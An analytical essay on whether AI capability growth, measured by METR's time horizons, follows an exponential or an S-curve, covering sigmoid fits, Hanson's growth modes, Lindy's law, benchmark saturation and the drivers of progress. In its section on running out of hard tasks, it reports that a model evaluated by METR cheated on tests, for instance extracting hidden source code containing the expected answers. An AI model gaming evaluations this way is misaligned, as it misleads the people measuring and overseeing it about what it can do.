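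In the theorem, a component that has yet to reach its inflection point holds the whole product close to zero, but the product already grows at full speed because every component grows exponentially from the start. With four components and α = 6, f begins at about e^(−60) of its final level. The fitted model behaves differently because of the 1 in the bracket. Reasoning multiplies the horizon by 1 until it arrives, so it neither holds the total down nor adds to its growth. When it arrives, the growth rate can rise. The theorem's steadily falling growth rate therefore does not carry over to the fitted model, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether AI progress has already begun to slow.

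The ceiling does carry over from the theorem to the fitted model. The theorem's product can't exceed 1, and the fitted horizon can't exceed γ₁(1 + γ₂). Any fixed set of saturating components has a limit, so continued exponential growth needs new components. Ge and colleagues accept that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another on the scale of reasoning will come. They also say that validating their assumption that the components multiply still needs substantial work.

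### Splitting past growth into S-curves

Researchers modelled growth as a sum of logistic curves long before anyone applied the method to AI. *Bi-logistic growth* (Meyer, 1994) models systems with two logistic phases, which can overlap or follow one another. Marchetti and colleagues then applied the model to national populations, describing England's as the sum of a curve centred on 1540 with a limit of 5 million and another centred on 1892 that adds 48 million. The midpoints are 352 years apart, but the curves take only 132 and 166 years to go from 10% to 90%, so the plateau between them is easy to see. For Japan, the first curve is centred on 1537 and adds 28 million people, and the second is centred on 1950 and adds 103 million.

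Marchetti and colleagues needed four overlapping curves for the United States, and they concede that "equally good alternative fits exist" and that the interpretation is fuzzy. When curves overlap as much as those in the 24-month row above, the data barely constrain how many there are or where one ends and the next begins. They also fitted one large S-curve through the midpoints of the four, an exercise they call acrobatic. That curve levels off at around 390 million people in roughly 2100. More importantly, they say that the method cannot predict what comes next. Each new logistic needs its own ceiling, which the earlier ones do not determine.

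Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, used one population with a moving limit instead of adding separate curves. The ceiling itself rises along an S-curve as new technologies spread:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K(t))

They reanalysed England and Japan this way and report that both cases appear to support the model. If the ceiling in the model keeps rising exponentially at a rate g below r, N settles at a fraction 1 − g/r of the ceiling and grows at rate g for as long as the ceiling does. For example, if N would double every year without a limit and the ceiling doubles every two years, N stays at half the ceiling indefinitely. Being at half the ceiling, which is the inflection point of a single logistic, is therefore not a sign of a slowdown in this case.

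Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied the additive version to AI in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitting a sum of logistics to the cumulative number of notable AI systems since the 1950s. They found that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and expect it to fade around 2035 to 2040 without fundamental innovation. But the number of systems built is a poor measure of how capable they are. The predicted fading is also built into the model, because every fitted curve has to level off and the forecast includes no further curve.

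### Kurzweil and the supply of successors

The best-known argument that new S-curves will keep coming is from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that each approach to a problem improves exponentially until it exhausts its potential, and then a new approach takes over. He counts five approaches in computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century machines on a logarithmic axis, and the line bent upward. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001.

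Kurzweil was therefore claiming faster-than-exponential growth. For the doubling time to shrink, each new technology must arrive sooner or bring larger gains than the last. He expects this because people use each generation of tools to build the next, and because more money flows into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he calls the pattern a cascade of S-curves and adds that the pressure to find a new approach grows as the limits of the old one become apparent.

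Pressure alone did not produce a faster aircraft than the SR-71. Kurzweil describes transport as resting at the top of an S-curve because communication technology now meets many of the needs that travel once served. That may be partly right, and it fits the lack of customers for faster aircraft. But it also makes the theory hard to test, because a successor would count as confirming the cascade, while the absence of one could be explained by a lack of need. To be useful for forecasting, the theory would have to identify in advance which technologies will get a successor.

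Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing data points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil answered that adding more points makes the trends clearer. That is a good answer for computers, since nobody could find a machine from 1901 that beats one from 2001 on price and speed. But it does not settle whether computing is typical of technology in general.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with logistic curves, objected that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of a larger S-curve for an exponential. Jin and colleagues note that Modis had himself fitted a logistic to 28 historical milestones. Successive S-curves can add up to a larger S-curve, as they do when each new one adds less than the one before. But without an estimate of the larger curve's ceiling, we cannot tell from Modis's objection when growth will slow.

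### Growth that speeds up with each step

The economist Robin Hanson also divides history into stages, but his stages are exponentials with no ceiling. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes two million years of world output as a combination of three growth modes, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. The May 2000 draft gives doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. The actual economy was then doubling about every 15 years, which Hanson attributes to a slow, unfinished transition to industry.

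In the simplest version, output is a sum of exponentials, N = Σ Aᵢe^(gᵢt). Its growth rate is the average of the rates gᵢ, weighted by each mode's share of output. As the fastest mode gains share, the average rises, and it does so at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the gᵢ:

d(N′/N)/dt = Var(g) ≥ 0

The growth rate of a sum of exponentials with different rates can only rise, the reverse of Theorem 3.1, in which the growth rate of a product of plain sigmoids can only fall. In Hanson's model, the old mode never has to run out, because the new one outgrows it. A new mode may also be visible long before it has much effect on the total. According to Hanson, for example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double.

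Hanson points out that fast-growing activities almost always slow down as the size of the economy around them limits their growth. Very rarely, one changes the economy enough that total growth speeds up too. He suggests that a new growth mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

Hanson concludes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. The forecast depends heavily on how he combines the modes. In the May draft, a plain sum of four exponentials gives a doubling time anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years, while the version he prefers, which lets each transition be sharper or more gradual, gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The timing is at least as uncertain, since the preferred version would have put the next transition in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial mode had lasted for as many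 doublings of output as hunting or farming.

It is also uncertain whether history contains separate growth modes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that the much faster growth since the Industrial Revolution could reflect either a new mode or continuous acceleration. Hanson tested one form of continuous acceleration, a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for his modes. That is evidence against this curve, but smoother acceleration with random fluctuations remains possible. Hanson's preferred version of the model also contains only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, which are very little evidence for the size or date of a third.

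## Telling an exponential from an S-curve in AI data

Two million years of output estimates were not enough for Hanson to rule out smooth acceleration, and METR's chart covers only seven years. The main difficulty is that a logistic stays close to an exponential for most of its rise. Long before the inflection point, at date t₀, a logistic with ceiling K is nearly identical to the exponential Ke^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic by that exponential gives

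1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − N/K

The logistic therefore falls short of its early exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling that it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% too low, and at the inflection point it is 50% too low, which is one doubling. With an early doubling time of seven months, the gap grows like this:

| Months from the inflection point | Share of the ceiling | Exponential divided by logistic |
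|---|---|---|
| −14 | 20% | 1.25 |
| −7 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 7 | 67% | 3 |
| 14 | 80% | 5 |
| 21 | 89% | 9 |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated the horizons on a larger set of tasks, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. At the inflection point of a logistic S-curve, the value is half of what the early exponential trend would predict. Opus 4.5 could have been exactly at that point, with the trend predicting 640 minutes, and no one could have told from its measurement alone, because 640 is also within the interval. METR's notes on the limits of the method (2026) describe an error of about a factor of two in each direction as normal, and a larger error for recent models.

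Data from several models is more informative than data from one, partly because the models attempt the same tasks, which makes comparisons between them a little more precise. But collecting that data takes time. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the chart shows a trend over several years but not over shorter periods. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though the models came out 15 months apart. By 14 months after an inflection, the gap between the exponential and the S-curve would be fivefold and hard to miss. Even then, it would look smaller on a chart, because nobody knows the early exponential exactly, and a line fitted to all the points would be flatter than the early trend.

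The ceiling is even harder to estimate than the bend. On a logistic curve, it equals the current level divided by the fraction by which that level has fallen below the early exponential. For a model with a 320-minute horizon, a 5% shortfall implies a ceiling of 107 hours, and a 20% shortfall implies 27 hours. Measurements that may be off by a factor of two can't separate 5% from 20%. METR gives this sensitivity as a reason for not fitting a logistic. It also says a logistic fits poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but that reason is weaker, since a logistic with a distant ceiling fits exponential data as well as an exponential does.

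### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, used some 35,000 fits to simulated data to measure how accurately a forecaster can estimate an S-curve's ceiling. His rule of thumb, from work with Alain Debecker, is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling will be below 20%, with 90% confidence.

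METR's data are far less precise than that. The other condition is circular for a forecaster, who would already have to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half the distance to it. The rule also assumes that growth is logistic, so it can't help anyone choose between a logistic and an exponential.

Fitted S-curves tend to level off too low, even when an expert fits them. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that they flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noise in the data makes this worse. To compensate, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling. He estimated that by 2007 he had made at least 15,000 fits to real data. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low after ten years.

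### A plateau fitted to METR's chart

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues reported that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They fitted a simple sigmoid to METR's horizons, in minutes, for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic, but found its inflection far in the future.

They then fitted their two-component model. The base component had its inflection on 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model, and the reasoning component would reach its own on 6 June 2026. They suggest that the cost of scaling up models had become prohibitive, and that reasoning training kept progress going as the base component slowed. They also tried the same two-component structure with exponentials and with splines, which are flexible curves made of joined polynomials. The errors were:

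| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two sigmoid components | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two spline components | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two exponential components | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The scores can't be used to rank the shapes, or to conclude that S-curves fit best, because the models were fitted by different criteria. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the component models maximise the likelihood of the results on individual tasks. Only the simple sigmoid was chosen to minimise the quantity in the table. The model with two exponential components can reproduce METR's exponential almost perfectly if the contribution of reasoning is set near zero, so it should be able to score about as well, yet its error is more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different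 criteria make the comparison unfair.

Fitting in minutes also makes the curve's shape depend mostly on the last few models. A 10% error on the 173-minute horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, while a 10% error on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds 0.3. Putting GPT-2's horizon at 20 seconds instead of two, a tenfold error, would add only 0.09. A logarithmic scale, on which a tenfold error counts the same for every model, suits this question better because the claim is about proportional growth and METR's measurement errors are also roughly proportional.

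The bend in the last few models is small. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August 2025. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have reached 194 minutes by the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That is about 20 minutes more than METR measured for that model, but within the uncertainty interval of 81 to 411 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which most of 2025's progress took place. When METR enlarged the suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, a much bigger change than the 20-minute gap.

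### How the two curves fared

Problems with the simple sigmoid soon appeared. Its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, and the reported error limits that height. The mean squared error is 27.37 over 15 models, so the curve can't miss any model by more than about 20 minutes. Grok 4, released a month after the inflection point, had a horizon of 109 minutes, so the curve was at most 129 minutes at that time. It was lower at the inflection point, so its ceiling is at most about 260 minutes, or 4.3 hours.

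METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart at 289 minutes on 19 December 2025. That was seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but the model is not among the preprint's 15. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Both estimates come from the larger suite, which gives higher values for recent models. But raising the sigmoid's ceiling by 55%, as much as GPT-5's horizon rose, only brings it to 6.7 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so that model alone does not quite refute the simple sigmoid. With Mythos Preview as well, the curve is very hard to defend.

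The two-component model is harder to judge. Ge and colleagues say that its forecasts are similar to those of METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Doubling every seven months from 173 minutes gives 3.7 hours in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, and 5 hours in May, when METR added Mythos Preview. The measured values were roughly three times as high, so both the two-component model and the seven-month exponential were much too low. We can't tell from these results which of the two has the right shape, because their forecasts only diverge after early July.

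Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame". That seems fair for the simple sigmoid but premature for the two-component model. Ge and colleagues claimed less than this criticism suggests. They call continued exponential growth plausible, and warn that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to and used more parameters than METR did. They also left out many possible components, such as improvements in training data.

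The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still places the inflection point in the past and still disclaims any rigorous forecast, but it now also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The fits show only that a plateau was compatible with the data up to November 2025, so they do not establish the title's claim that growth was not exponential.

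### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis on LessWrong, avoids some of these problems by fitting the tasks and the trend together. Its model, taken from educational testing, gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The analysis tries four shapes for ability over time. Because ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially.

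The four shapes fit about equally well. On an estimate of how well each predicts results left out of the fit, they differ by at most about six points. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon are very different (95% intervals in brackets):

| Ability over time | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
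| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The saturating curve is an S-curve in ability, so it is a different hypothesis from Ge and colleagues' S-curve in minutes. On a logarithmic axis, their simple sigmoid has no inflection point and becomes steadily less steep. Whether an inflection has passed therefore depends partly on the scale.

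The data were equally uninformative about explosive growth. When the reanalysis fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, its estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption. The power law could have curved either way, but the fit was slightly superexponential, so the reanalysis gives no evidence of a slowdown. Its intervals are also too narrow because it treats the human times as exact.

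This analysis used only the models from METR's newer suite. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that he expected the curved alternatives to fit the earlier trend badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly superexponential power law would fit best. A second analysis with all the data did not support this, since the scores of the four shapes differed by only about three points. But it also showed a kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that a single smooth curve fits poorly, so the four shapes may score about the same partly because they all miss the kink.

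Leaving out individual results is also a weak test of forecasting, because the same AI model's other results stay in the fit. Hiding the most recent models and seeing which curve predicts them is a better test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares candidate curves by how well they predict unseen data, and finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures. That counts against a slowdown so far, but a new component early in its own S-curve would also produce acceleration.

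### Counting systems and papers

Researchers can get longer records by counting AI systems instead of measuring what they can do. Jin and colleagues fitted the sum of three logistic curves to the cumulative number of notable AI systems. The curves are centred on 1957, 1993 and 2024, with ceilings of 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. Their sum explains 99.96% of the variance, while an exponential explains 94.5%. Jin and colleagues take this as strong evidence against continued exponential growth.

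But the data end in 2023, before the midpoint of the third wave, which had reached only about 42% of its fitted ceiling. The log-periodic power law, a very different formula usually used to describe financial bubbles, fit the data almost as well. In this formula, growth speeds up towards a critical date. It scored 168.9 on the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters, compared with 168.6 for the three logistics (lower is better).

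Jin and colleagues then fitted a logistic to the number of AI papers on a preprint server and again found a midpoint around 2024. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they assumed a logistic both times and both records end in 2023. Fits biased towards a low ceiling tend to put the midpoint near the end of the data. The counts also don't measure capability, so this method would show a slowdown if laboratories built half as many notable systems and each was a larger advance.

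### Lindy's law

Forecasters who can't tell from the data whether a trend is exponential or an S-curve still need a default assumption. Astral Codex Ten argues that they shouldn't assume the trend is about to flatten, and gives two examples of forecasters who made that mistake. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would soon level off, but in many countries they kept falling at the same pace. The World Energy Outlook kept predicting that solar deployment would stop accelerating, but deployment continued to grow at the same rate.

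These examples show that the mistake is common, but not how common, because Astral Codex Ten chose them for their failed forecasts. Farmer and Lafond's thousands of hindcasts are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion for about a decade ahead, at least for technologies whose costs were already falling.

For processes that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, which holds that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that the present is probably an ordinary moment in the life of the trend. If the current era of AI scaling began in 2019, it has lasted seven years. It will end within two more only if its total life is under nine years, which would mean that more than 7/9 of it has passed. The chance that a random moment falls so late is

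1 − 7/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22%

More generally, a trend of age T lasts at least x more years with probability T/(T + x). A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another seven years and a 7/17, or 41%, chance of lasting another ten. Under this rule, an imminent plateau is unlikely, but the trend will more likely than not end within a decade.

Someone who applied the rule every day of a trend's life would be right as often as the rule predicts, because 2/9 of those days fall in the last 2/9 of the trend, however long it lasts. But people tend to ask about a trend after it has become famous, rather than at a random time, and that may be late in its life.

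The answer also depends on when the trend is taken to have started. Astral Codex Ten says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. If the speed-up that Ho and colleagues found in April 2024 is real, the present trend is only about two years old, and the chance that it ends within another two is 50%. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took over image recognition, lowers the chance to 12.5%.

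The estimate also depends on what "on average" means. In the formula above, seven years is the trend's median remaining life, and the mean is infinite. Astral Codex Ten assumes a Pareto distribution, one of a family of long-tailed curves, but says it does not know what that means for AI. If seven years is the mean instead, the matching Pareto distribution puts the chance of the trend ending within two years at 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%. A trend can also end by speeding up, so none of these figures is the probability of a plateau.

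Lindy's law is a fair reply to someone who expects AI progress to flatten now simply because all exponentials end. But its answers range from 12.5% to 50%, which is too wide a range to be useful for much else. Forecasters also know something about the process driving AI progress, such as how fast companies are building data centres, and Astral Codex Ten agrees that a good model of that process is better than Lindy's law.

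### When the test runs out of hard tasks

More years of data would help tell the curves apart only if METR can measure new models as well as it measured old ones. To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks on which the model usually fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the larger suite was nearly saturated. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and for 26 of those METR relies on estimated times. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and none takes over 30.

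When a model passes most of the long tasks, it has too few failures to limit the upper end of its confidence interval. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 to eight hours or to 20.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that doing better on easy tasks can shorten a model's estimated time horizon. When its author changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted success curve shallower, and with no tasks above 30 hours to constrain it, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

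Other reasonable choices also lower the estimate for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the public tasks gives 7 hours 11 minutes. Correcting for errors in the task lengths as well gives about 5 hours 20 minutes, though that correction is very uncertain. Long tasks are especially likely to have overestimated lengths, because some rank among the longest only through error. Going from 5 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours is more than one doubling, so the choice of method alone can shift the estimate by as much as the gap between an exponential and a logistic at its inflection point.

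The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June, are even less certain. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
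|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most important long tasks. The range from 11.3 to 270 hours spans 4.6 doublings, or about two years and eight months of progress at one doubling every seven months. Progress since Opus 4.6 would seem to have stalled at the lowest value and to have been explosive at the highest.

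METR considers none of the three values robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may well be right, but because it relies on the trend, it can't serve as evidence that the trend has continued.

The same problem affects any model with a time horizon above about 16 hours. If METR reported each one only as "at least 16 hours", a chart of those lower bounds would show a plateau even if the models were improving faster than ever. Longer tasks would solve this, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of one human attempt at a 160-hour task at $8,000 or more, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Each time the horizon doubles, METR needs tasks twice as long to measure it.

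## What has driven AI progress since 2019, and what could flatten it

Longer tasks would make METR's chart more accurate, but it would still show only the combined progress from several sources. These sources can slow down at different times, and one may near a limit years before overall progress does. The four main sources since 2019 have been pretraining, reasoning training, the computing power ("compute") that models use while working on a problem, and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute.

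### Pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Compute and data go in, and developers track the loss, which falls as the predictions improve. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to the losses of more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. If a developer splits compute C optimally between model size and data, the reducible loss, L − E, is proportional to C^(−0.154). Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 30% of the reducible loss. This curve has no inflection point. Its returns diminish from the start, because each step takes ten times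 as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by less.

Companies rarely publish their models' losses, but OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports them for the company's models since GPT-3.5. It measures the loss, also called log-perplexity, on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models did not train on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 is equivalent to a choice between 2.1.

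*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The first line drops by only about 0.09 in total, and the loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. So OpenAI's base models (its models straight after pretraining) seem to have improved very little on this measure for almost three years after GPT-4.

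A forecaster who saw those losses in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that pretraining was nearly finished. The two-component fit by Ge and colleagues supported that conclusion, since it placed the inflection of its base component in November 2024. The loss then began to fall faster than before. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pretraining has not levelled off. That is a fair reading of 2026, but the same figures also show a long near-plateau that ended without any warning in the data. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI's help with the research.

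The size of the acceleration is less certain than its direction. All the test data is code from one company, and a newer model may predict it better partly because its training data includes more recent code of the same kind. OpenAI says the choice of dataset matters, and that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The loss also has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. At 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero within five years, so this linear decline can't last long. The floor also determines what share of the reducible loss recent gains have removed. If the floor were zero, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 16%, which takes about three times as much compute under the 2022 formula. If it were 0.6, the same drop would remove 48%, which takes more than 70 times as much, though the exponent may be different for OpenAI's code. OpenAI expects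 progress on the loss to slow near the floor while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence. If so, a flattening loss curve would not imply a plateau in capability.

The supply of text could limit pretraining. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that if trends continued, developers would be training on the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. They could still reuse the same text or train on model-generated text, but neither is a perfect substitute for new human writing.

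### Reasoning training

According to OpenAI, chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, greatly increases capability without lowering the pretraining loss. It is therefore a separate component of progress from pretraining. Developers improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1, in late 2024.

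The gains were fastest over the following year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% between roughly the start of 2025 and that October. Over the same period, the best score rose from 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, which tests research-level mathematics, and from 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. They write that this happened largely without larger training runs, and infer that developers have more clever techniques to find and that further progress is more likely than a plateau.

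Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same period in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He compared the slopes of charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. Giving a model 100 times as much compute to think with raised its score about as much as using 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. He estimated that a gain equal to one GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

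Companies could afford enormous increases at first because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of the budget. The next table sets the cost of pretraining at 100 and multiplies reinforcement learning by ten in each row:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

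Suppose each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning brings the same gain. The first increase costs almost nothing, but the third costs more than everything before it. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total budget. If a company had been multiplying its reinforcement learning budget by ten every four months and had to slow to multiplying it by 4.5 each year, it would go from 3 tenfold increases a year to 0.65. Reinforcement learning's yearly contribution to progress would fall by almost 80%. The total gains from reinforcement learning would then look like an S-curve over time, even though each tenfold increase still brought the same gain.

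Ord also gives a reason why reinforcement learning needs so much compute. Pretraining provides a correct answer to learn from at every token. An agent may produce a million tokens in one attempt at a long task and learn only whether it passed. If it passes with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. That is 1 bit when p is 50%, but only 0.011 when the model passes one time in a thousand. Longer tasks make this worse, because each attempt costs more and the early attempts nearly always fail.

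The same formula suggests a reply to Ord. If better pretraining raises the success rate from one in a thousand to one in ten, each attempt carries 0.47 bits, about 40 times as much. Reinforcement learning would then become much more productive without a larger budget. Developers can also score intermediate steps in addition to the final result. Ord's slopes come from early reasoning models on a few benchmarks, so the millionfold figure may not hold for later methods. But his argument about budgets doesn't depend on the exact slope. Once reinforcement learning is the largest part of the budget, it can't keep outgrowing the rest.

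Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable way to check answers. In some work, success is hard to define or slow to confirm, and Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. So reasoning training might approach its ceiling in mathematics and coding when it has barely begun to work elsewhere.

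### Compute spent at inference

Inference is the use of a finished model. Developers can spend more compute on it by letting the model reason for longer or by running several attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one right answer, and twenty give 99%. The second ten attempts use as much compute as the first ten but add only about 10 percentage points. These gains also depend on someone being able to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. When nobody can, extra attempts help much less.

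Inference compute rose sharply with the first reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and visible chains of reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another. Their effects are therefore hard to separate, and some of the progress that Ge and colleagues' fit attributes to reasoning may come from the extra inference compute.

A company pays for pretraining once but for inference every time somebody uses the model, so what an answer is worth limits how much it makes sense to spend on inference. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026 at list prices, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, it was $23,000. If the median kept rising by 62% a month for a year, it would reach almost $800,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably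 below list price, and models usually get cheaper, but spending per researcher can't grow at this rate for long.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is equivalent to multiplying the available compute by 2.8 each year. Meanwhile, the compute used in frontier training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, so "effective compute", the product of the two, grew almost 13-fold a year.

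If physical compute had stopped growing, effective compute would still have risen 2.8-fold a year, provided algorithms kept improving at the same rate. That assumption is generous, because researchers need compute to test new ideas, and some ideas only help in very large models.

Companies keep their best methods secret, so it is difficult to say when this component rose fastest. It may be rising unusually fast now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who considers gains in compute efficiency "one very large component" of the recent acceleration in AI research. Algorithms face no physical limit comparable to the supply of electricity, although any given task must require some minimum amount of compute. Progress could also slow because good ideas become harder to find. OpenAI expects the opposite, and thinks AI could produce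 an avalanche of fundamental improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027. This forecast comes from a company that sells AI, and is based on what its models have recently done in mathematics.

### When the pace changed

METR's estimates of the doubling time get shorter as the period they cover becomes more recent. The first row below is from Kwa and colleagues' original paper, and the other two are from the re-estimate that METR (2026) published in January:

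| Period | Doubling time | Growth in time horizon per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The rows are not fully comparable. The re-estimate covered only 14 of the 33 models that had earlier estimates, and left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they could not run on the new system without major changes. Its larger task suite also gives higher values for recent models, which makes recent growth look faster. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. Lowering the latest horizon by 20% would lengthen the 89-day figure to only about 93 days, so corrections of that size don't explain the speed-up.

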